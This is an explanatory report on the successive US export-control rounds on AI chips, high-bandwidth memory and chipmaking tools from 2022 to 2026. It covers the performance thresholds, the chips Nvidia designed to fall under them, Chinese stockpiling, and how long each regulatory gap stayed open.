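# Successive US Restrictions on AI Hardware and Whether They Can Keep China from Scaling AI

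## What the restrictions cover and why they target computing power

US export controls on AI hardware require companies to get a government licence before sending China advanced AI chips, the memory inside them, or the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad set in October 2022. It has since tightened them in several rounds, each meant to close gaps left by the previous one, and has relaxed them in between. The most recent round, in November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that use American chips remotely in data centres outside China. All these rules target compute, the computing power available for training, testing and running AI models. American officials expect a country short of compute to fall behind in AI. Much of the dispute about the controls is about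 how short of compute China will be, and for how long.

### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used ones, released the H100 in 2022, and analysts still use that chip as a unit of comparison. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and supply it fast enough to keep the die busy. Advanced packaging connects the die and the memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, places them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

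Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the HBM. TSMC and the memory makers buy their most complex machines from ASML, a Dutch company that has no competitors for those machines.

Few firms can do this work because making chips is so exacting. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the basic cycle in *How AI Chips Are Made*. A factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask, develops the pattern, etches away the material in the gaps, and starts again with the next layer. A chip takes hundreds of steps, and contamination or a faulty tool at any of them can ruin it. The yield, or share of chips without defects, largely determines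 how many chips a plant can sell and at what cost.

Printing finer patterns on a chip requires light of a shorter wavelength. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV). An EUV machine costs more than $100 million, and only a handful of companies have acquired any, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). China has none from ASML because the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked a sale that would have delivered the first one in 2019.

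The bottleneck in AI chip production shifted from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of those designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14%, according to Epoch AI. A country that can make good logic dies but little HBM will therefore still produce few finished AI chips.

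China is roughly in that position. Huawei designs its main AI chips, the Ascend series, and the partly state-owned manufacturer SMIC fabricates logic dies for them. In 2022, SMIC reached a fairly advanced process (7 nanometres) using only DUV machines, by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Memory is harder for China. Its leading memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing an advanced type of HBM in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put CXMT's yield at only 20% to 30%. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November 2026, and that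 Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the manufacturer.

### How analysts count compute

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean anything, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

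Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

US rules use a related measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. If it performs 4-bit operations twice as fast, its TPP at that precision is also 8,000. Most chips trade precision for speed in about this way, so they usually rank the same on both measures.

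Both are ratings on paper that leave out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, which can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An H100e total may therefore overstate the capacity of a country whose chips have respectable arithmetic speed but poor memory.

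### Why officials chose compute as the lever

Developers use compute for training, inference, and experiments. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model for users. Experiments are trial runs to find out what is worth training at full scale. The final training run takes up only a minority of research and development compute (Denain and Wu 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Developers use the rest to run tests at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which draws on media reporting. Epoch AI estimates from near-final figures for 2025 that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and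 training together and $2.7 billion on inference.

A lab short of computing power may therefore train a smaller model, try fewer ideas, or train a good model but be unable to serve everyone who wants it. AI Frontiers noted that the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

The official case for the controls was mostly about training. Researchers had observed that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. US officials followed this work closely before 2022 and concluded that if the pattern held, whoever lacked advanced chips would struggle to build advanced AI. The number of chips used in training was rising. Grunewald and Phenicie give an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and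 a reported 25,000 of a later, faster type for GPT-4 in 2023. They also cite an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 27% to using better ones and 33% to training for longer. A developer that can obtain neither more chips nor better ones can increase its training compute only by training for longer.

President Biden's national security adviser also made the connection publicly. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) told an audience at the National Defense University that developing advanced AI takes large volumes of advanced chips. Chips are also a more practical target than the data, talent and good algorithms that AI needs. Ideas cross borders through papers and people, but chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and customs officers can in principle stop them.

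### How an export control works

The restrictions work mainly by requiring export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code and a technical description. Its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Anyone who wants to send these items to China must apply for a licence, and BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", so the requirement usually amounts to a ban. BIS instead decides case by case on chipmaking equipment bound for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

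Other controls depend on who is buying the goods or how they will be used. The Entity List names companies and institutions that a seller may need a licence to supply, even with goods it could ship freely to other buyers in the same country. The 2022 rule also requires a licence for certain items that will go into a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip plant, and restricts American citizens and companies from helping such plants without a licence.

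The restrictions would achieve little if they covered only goods exported from the United States, because most AI chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on them. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip and order it from TSMC. If TSMC makes the chip with American equipment and the chip meets the rule's other conditions, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even if the chip never passes through the United States. BIS created two such rules in October 2022, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and widened a third to cover more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

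The United States still relies on other governments. It began its campaign to keep EUV machines out of China in 2018 with requests to the Netherlands, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chipmaking tools similar to the American ones soon after October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also needs foreign cooperation to check where goods end up. Under a policy that accompanied BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a company whose government delays an inspection for 60 days goes onto a list of unverified buyers, and it can be added to the Entity List after a further 60-day process.

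Licensing shipments also does not restrict a chip that stays in, say, Malaysia and runs calculations for a customer in Shanghai. The November 2026 round addresses such remote access by requiring a licence for the use of the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

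### What the United States said it wanted

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to track its own citizens. BIS intended to limit China's ability to obtain such chips or further develop AI for these purposes, but the rule covers the whole country. BIS argued that China deliberately blends its civilian and military industries, which makes it hard to tell what an item is for and weakens any control based on intended use.

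Three weeks earlier, the White House had described a broader goal in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

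The change from a sliding scale to the largest possible lead helps explain why the US has repeatedly tightened its restrictions. Under a sliding scale, the government can release an older chip once American buyers have a newer one, and China can improve as long as the gap stays the same. Under a policy of keeping the largest possible lead, any remaining way for China to obtain compute is a reason to tighten the restrictions again. Sullivan gave no figure for how large a lead would be enough.

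Later policy has not always held to that line. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, described the Trump administration's strategy in October 2025 as denying powerful AI compute to rivals. The administration then approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. *AI Chips*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, welcomed the approval as a return to the sliding scale.

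### What it would mean to keep China from scaling

People who argue over whether the controls "work" often have different outcomes in mind. The controls might stop China from building frontier AI, meaning models as capable as the best in the world, or only delay it. Or they might hold China's compute to a small share of America's without stopping China from building frontier AI or delaying it by any fixed time. These claims need different evidence, and the same fact can support one and count against another.

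The controls can be said to have stopped China only if no Chinese lab can gather enough compute for a current frontier model. National totals do not settle this, since, as Barath Harithas argues for CSIS, China needs only one lab with enough chips. He judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. He saw the controls as a way to make competing progressively harder, rather than as a perfect embargo. With single models needing millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer suffice. More recent evidence suggests that competing is indeed getting harder. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But one site's capacity does not set the limit for a whole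 country, particularly as Chinese developers reportedly already train models across several data centres.

Delay can be measured by how long after an American model a Chinese model reaches the same level. This capability lag is fairly easy to observe, but it is harder to know what the lag would have been without the controls. An AI Frontiers article attempts this comparison for chipmaking, where the lost EUV delivery of 2019 gives a definite starting point, and concludes that SMIC would probably have become a far larger producer of AI chips without the controls. The same article found, in July 2025, that the controls had not seriously slowed progress on the models themselves. A long delay in making chips evidently need not cause a long delay in making models, at least while there are other ways to get chips.

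Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The controls look most successful when judged by these shares, but the United States would have had a large lead without them, and smuggled chips are hard to detect in customs data.

A country with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute could in principle support one developer on the scale of OpenAI, if it were willing to take the chips away from everyone else. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world total for all its research, training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if China kept buying a tenth of it, its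 purchases would grow just as fast.

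## How each round answered the gap left by the last

How much compute China can buy depends partly on how long each way around the rules stays open. The United States has closed some within a year but left others open for four years.

The first round covered only EUV machines, so after losing the EUV delivery in 2019, Chinese plants could still buy ASML's DUV machines and the American tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but it reserved its strictest policy for items needed only for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Most tools can make several generations of chip, so suppliers could keep shipping the kind of equipment that SMIC used for its 7-nanometre process.

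### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

On 7 October 2022, BIS introduced a licence requirement for supplying Chinese plants that made advanced chips, which for logic chips meant roughly 16 nanometres and below. It covered even ordinary items if the seller knew they were going to such a plant. The controls on chipmaking tools took effect the same day, and those on AI chips two weeks later.

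The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP, which is speed times bit length, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting its memory.

Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992, which was 4% over the speed limit. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for such links. BIS had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 to seek licences for the A100 and H100, and it appears to have written the general definition around the A100, the slower of the two.

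A chip could fall outside the definition by failing either condition, and Nvidia chose the one that hurt its customers less. It kept the A100's processor, cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800, which became public in November 2022. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had done the same to the H100 to make the H800. The H800 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,824, more than three times the limit. But its links carry only about 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 900.

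Link speed matters because developers train a large model by dividing it among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Chips with slow links spend part of their time waiting for data. Engineers can reduce this waiting by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating while data is in transit. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

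### October 2023: speed and density

Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that it had set the wrong limits. In its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so it removed link speed from the test (National Law Review, 2023). The A800 and H800 now needed licences because Nvidia had left their processors as fast as before.

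The rule also gave the speed measure its present name and a stricter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers usually count both operations in their data sheets, so the A100's figure of 312 doesn't need to be doubled. They also often advertise a higher speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS does not count it. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score applies.

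BIS then added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its applicable area, which covers only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS used this measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 on a die of 814 square millimetres, for a density of 19.4. If Nvidia divided that design into eight chips, each would have a TPP of 1,978 but the same density. BIS closed this gap before anyone had used it.

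For chips meant for data centres, the two measures together produce these limits:

| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice to BIS, unless it objects |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice to BIS, unless it objects |
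| Anything lower | Anything lower | No licence needed under these limits |

An exporter using the notice procedure may wait up to 25 days for an answer. A chip below all the limits can ship without notice, and Nvidia designed one, the H20. Reports of it appeared about three weeks after BIS announced the rule. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Because 2,368 is above 1,600, the chip must also keep its density below 3.2, so it needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The H20 is a slowed version of the H100 design with the same 814-square-millimetre die, so its density is about 2.9.

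BIS had also allowed companies to sell China slower processors with fast links when it dropped link speed from the test. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's. It also has more memory than the original H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, and can read it faster. The H20 is weak for training because it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But when a model generates text, the processor often spends more time fetching the model from memory than calculating, and the H20 can compete with the H100 on that kind of work.

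| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 limits | Licence under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2023 round also dealt with buyers outside China. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using restricted chips in data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to a long list of countries from which chips might reach China, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it was located. BIS only asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules for the data centres.

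Some gaps lay outside BIS's powers. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that American engineers could give up their citizenship and work for Chinese chipmakers, since part of the rule applied only to "US persons". BIS discouraged this but replied that it had no authority over immigration.

### December 2024: memory, tools and named companies

The limits on finished chips still let China buy the parts. Huawei could have a processor made in China and fit it with HBM from South Korea. In December 2024 BIS began requiring licences for HBM too, again using a density measure. The rule covered memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack, which included nearly all HBM then in production. It applied only to memory sold separately. HBM already attached to a processor counted as part of the chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with all 96 gigabytes.

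The same round also expanded the controls on chipmaking tools. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), China had responded to the earlier restrictions by building more chip plants and paying domestic companies to develop their own tools. BIS had added some tools to its list in October 2023, and it now added 24 more types, along with three types of chip-design and production software, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some foreign-made tools because they contain chips that can't be made without American technology.

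Along with the tool controls, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Exporters had asked for names because the 2022 rule depended on what a seller knew about a plant, and a seller could honestly not know whether a customer in Shanghai was making 28-nanometre or 7-nanometre chips. Once BIS lists a company, the seller no longer has to work that out. But the list covers only the companies named on it, and BIS expected to keep adding more.

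### January 2025: chip factories and the rest of the world

BIS issued two more rules in January 2025, about six weeks after the December round. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the sequence.

One round of restrictions dealt with customers who hide who they are buying for. The United States had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a die that TSMC had made. The order had reportedly come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC had the design files but had relied on its customer's account of what the chip was for.

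BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring manufacturers to treat an advanced logic chip as restricted unless a trusted party shows otherwise. A BIS-approved designer can attest that the chip is below the limits. Otherwise, either an approved packaging company or the manufacturer, if it packages the chip outside China, must verify that the chip has few enough transistors, in most cases below 30 billion. A manufacturer can check the transistor count itself, whereas TPP depends on how the designer intends the chip to run. BIS also added Sophgo to the Entity List.

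The other January rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt with shipments through third countries by extending licensing to almost the whole world. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights, or internal numbers, of the most advanced unpublished models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the rest received a quota. The standard quota was 790 million TPP in total through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

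Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration promised to issue a replacement later. Companies in Malaysia and many other countries could therefore keep importing advanced chips without a licence.

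The decision also created doubt about the 2023 round's licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters began asking whether it still applied once BIS had stopped enforcing the rule. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to continue seeking those licences. It added that legitimate data centre operators could continue using the chips they already had.

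### From the H20 to remote access

In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20 without changing the published limits. It used a power in the 2022 rule that lets BIS tell individual companies they need a licence for a particular product because it might end up in, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia received such a notice on 9 April and soon announced that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, the two specifications that the 2023 limits had left out.

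The government allowed the H20 again within a few months. From then on it tightened some rules while loosening others. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, because a listed company could otherwise buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In November, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that change for a year. The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips, including the H200, with case-by-case review.

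The government did not act on remote access until November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as aligning controls on remote use with existing controls on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also extended licensing to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips would be diverted, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. For those five countries, the new rule did much of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have done 18 months earlier.

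### A chase or a series of choices

The sequence can be read as a predictable chase, in which the government publishes a limit, companies design around it, and the government publishes another, but officials may also have been deciding each time how much compute to let China have. BIS has often described its work as a chase, saying that it was preventing "workarounds" or closing "loopholes". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported that press sources in October 2023 already expected further updates at least once a year. In its December 2024 rule, however, BIS called the controls since 2022 "calibrated" to affect advanced chip production without doing much damage to global supply chains, which fits the second reading better.

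One way to tell a chase from calibration is to look at what BIS officials knew when they left a gap open. If they were calibrating, they should have known about the gap and had a reason for leaving it, whereas in a chase it should have surprised them.

The A800 and H800 seem to have surprised BIS. It wrote that it had since learned how useful such chips were for training, and it removed the condition that had allowed their export at the next opportunity.

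The H20 is harder to explain that way. BIS had just set three tiers of limits, with a ban at the top, a notice procedure in the middle and free export at the bottom. The H20 fell just inside the bottom tier, so the rule allowed its sale. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, she would control that chip the next day. The H20 was already public, yet her department allowed its sale for the remaining 13 months of her term. Officials already knew about the chip, but they may have thought it weak enough to sell, or they may have disagreed among themselves. The next administration banned the H20 and then allowed it again, although its specifications had not changed.

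Remote access fits neither account well. BIS described the practice in 2023, so it was no surprise, but there is little sign that anyone decided how much rented compute China should have. The agency was used to licensing shipments, and it first asked the industry how it might regulate a service. Three years then passed, during which one administration ended and the next discarded the rule that would have regulated much of the same activity.

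It is therefore fair to describe the first year as a chase, and the period when the H20 was on sale under Biden as calibration. Since 2025 the changes have followed shifts in American policy more than new gaps found by Nvidia or its customers. Morrison Foerster writes that the controls have expanded "in fits and starts". The state of US–China trade talks is probably a better guide to the next round than a list of known gaps.

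A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time, because the best chips keep improving. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip becomes about 4.5 times as fast in the 37 months between the October 2023 and November 2026 rounds. The H100 was 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so by the end of that period a new top chip would be about 30 times as fast as the H20. The researchers put the actual gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips at 23.6-fold and calculate that recent rule changes reduced it to 3.54-fold, so one relaxation can undo several years of this tightening.

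### How long the gaps stayed open

The table below shows the time from the decision that left each gap open to the announcement of the decision that closed it. The two gaps that depended on a chip's specifications lasted 12 and 18 months, while most of those involving parts, intermediaries or other countries lasted more than two years. The times are shorter when counted from the first public sign that someone was using the gap: 11 months for the A800, 17 for the H20 and three for the TSMC die in Huawei's processor. For remote access it was at least 37 months, because BIS had described the practice in October 2023. Closing a gap made only new purchases illegal, so chips that Chinese companies had already bought lawfully kept running.

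| Gap | Left open by | Closed by | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools for advanced chip plants | Block on EUV delivery, 2019 | October 2022, in part | 35–40 |
| Fast chips with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 |
| Chinese-owned buyers outside China | October 2022 | October 2023; in doubt from May 2025 to May 2026 | 12 |
| HBM sold separately | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 |
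| Orders to chip factories through other companies | October 2022 | January 2025 | 27 |
| Chips just below the 2023 limits (H20) | October 2023 | April 2025; reopened within months | 18 |
| Shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 |

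## Buying ahead of the next restriction

After October 2022, Chinese companies expected more rounds of restrictions, so they stocked up on the machines, memory and chips that seemed likely to be restricted next. As a result, suppliers had already delivered much of the newly banned hardware by the time several of the later rounds took effect.

### Chipmaking tools

The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, months before Japan and the Netherlands did. Tool makers take six months to a year to fill an order, so machines that Chinese plants ordered in late 2022 arrived during 2023. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) reported that imports of lithography machines had nearly quadrupled, and suggested that Chinese manufacturers had ordered them because they expected a ban.

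ASML underestimated how much Chinese customers would buy in 2023. In January it forecast sales to China of about $2.36 billion for the year, or 14% of its revenue. By the end of July, China had already imported $2.58 billion worth of Dutch lithography machines, nearly all from ASML, according to *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (Shen, 2023).

The Dutch government announced its own controls in June 2023, and they took full effect on 1 January 2024. TrendForce (2023) counted 21 Dutch machines arriving in October, worth $672.5 million, and 16 in November, worth $762.7 million. The average price rose from $32 million to almost $48 million, which suggests buyers were hurrying to get the more advanced models.

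Monthly imports fell by about a sixth after the deadline, from roughly 19 machines to 16. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reported a larger drop of 44.8%, but it compared the 32 machines that arrived in January and February 2024 with the total for all three months of the previous quarter. Most of the new purchases were for older processes that the rules still allowed.

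Chinese companies kept buying ASML's DUV machines. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group, estimates that as many as 90 a year may have reached China, according to HardverFokusz's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). China provided 41% of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 33% in 2025. By September 2026, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had enough of the machines for three years of expansion, according to Rahmoune's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* (2026).

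CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). As of September 2025, the United States had not done so.

A stock of one kind of chipmaking machine is of limited use without the others. By December 2024 SMIC had enough ASML machines to print 85,000 advanced wafers a month, counting its 14-nanometre lines, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But it was producing only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, because it was short of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers. The Dutch had given months of notice before restricting their machines, whereas the American tool controls had taken effect at once.

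### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies began stockpiling HBM almost a year before the United States restricted it. Huawei, Baidu and various start-ups had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The US plan to restrict HBM leaked to Bloomberg in August.

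BIS announced the restriction on 2 December and, as Morgan Lewis noted, gave companies until 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung used those four weeks to ship 7 million stacks to China, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Samsung had few other customers for the stacks because it had won little business from Western designers of AI chips. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to about 13 million stacks.

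Huawei's Ascend 910C carries 128 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, or 1.3 million if a fifth of them fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI estimates roughly 1 to 2 million Ascend chips.

A large part of this came from the four-week grace period. On the same assumptions, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made only 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025. If BIS had made the restriction effective immediately, Huawei might have run short of memory about a year earlier.

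The stockpile is still small by American standards. Epoch AI's production figures imply that a 910C is about 80% as fast as an H100 on paper, so 1.3 million of them would equal about 1 million H100e. Nvidia will produce that many in a little over two weeks in 2026 if Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100e for the year is right.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei also stockpiled logic dies through Sophgo's orders to TSMC. This was more evasion of an existing ban than early buying, but the effect was similar because Huawei already had the dies when BIS tightened the rules in January 2025.

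Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2 million are enough for 1 million chips, or about 750,000 after the 25% packaging losses that CSIS's industry sources reported. By the higher count, Huawei had enough dies for about 1.45 million chips before losses, close to the 1.6 million that China's HBM stock could supply.

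Huawei's TSMC dies gave SMIC time to expand. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the dies within nine months, but they expected SMIC to be making enough replacements by the end of 2025. CXMT was not ready to make enough replacement HBM, so the date the HBM runs out matters more.

### How long a stockpile lasts

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 it made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, which takes four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C, which takes eight. Allowing for packaging losses of 20%, that used:

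(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025 and saved part of its stock. That makes 430,000 chips in 2026, after which the stockpile is gone. It has lasted somewhat longer than Patel and colleagues forecast, since they expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. The amount of smuggled memory is very uncertain, but on Epoch AI's figures it changes when the stockpile runs out by months at most.

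The stockpile also consists largely of 16-gigabyte stacks of an older type, while Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. Huawei can use up the old memory only by continuing to make the 910C. It has turned to slower, non-HBM memory for half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's supply of HBM will depend on what Chinese companies can make and what it can smuggle.

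Growth in demand shortens the life of any stockpile. Suppose a company has a stock *S* and needs an amount *n* in the first year. If its need stays constant, the stock lasts *S* ÷ *n* years. If its need doubles each year, it uses *n*, then 2*n*, then 4*n*, and the stock lasts:

years = log₂(1 + *S* ÷ *n*)

For a company that needs 2.5 million stacks in the first year, this gives:

| Stock | Need stays constant | Need doubles each year |
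|---|---|---|
| 10 million stacks | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 million stacks | 8 years | 3.2 years |
| 40 million stacks | 16 years | 4.1 years |

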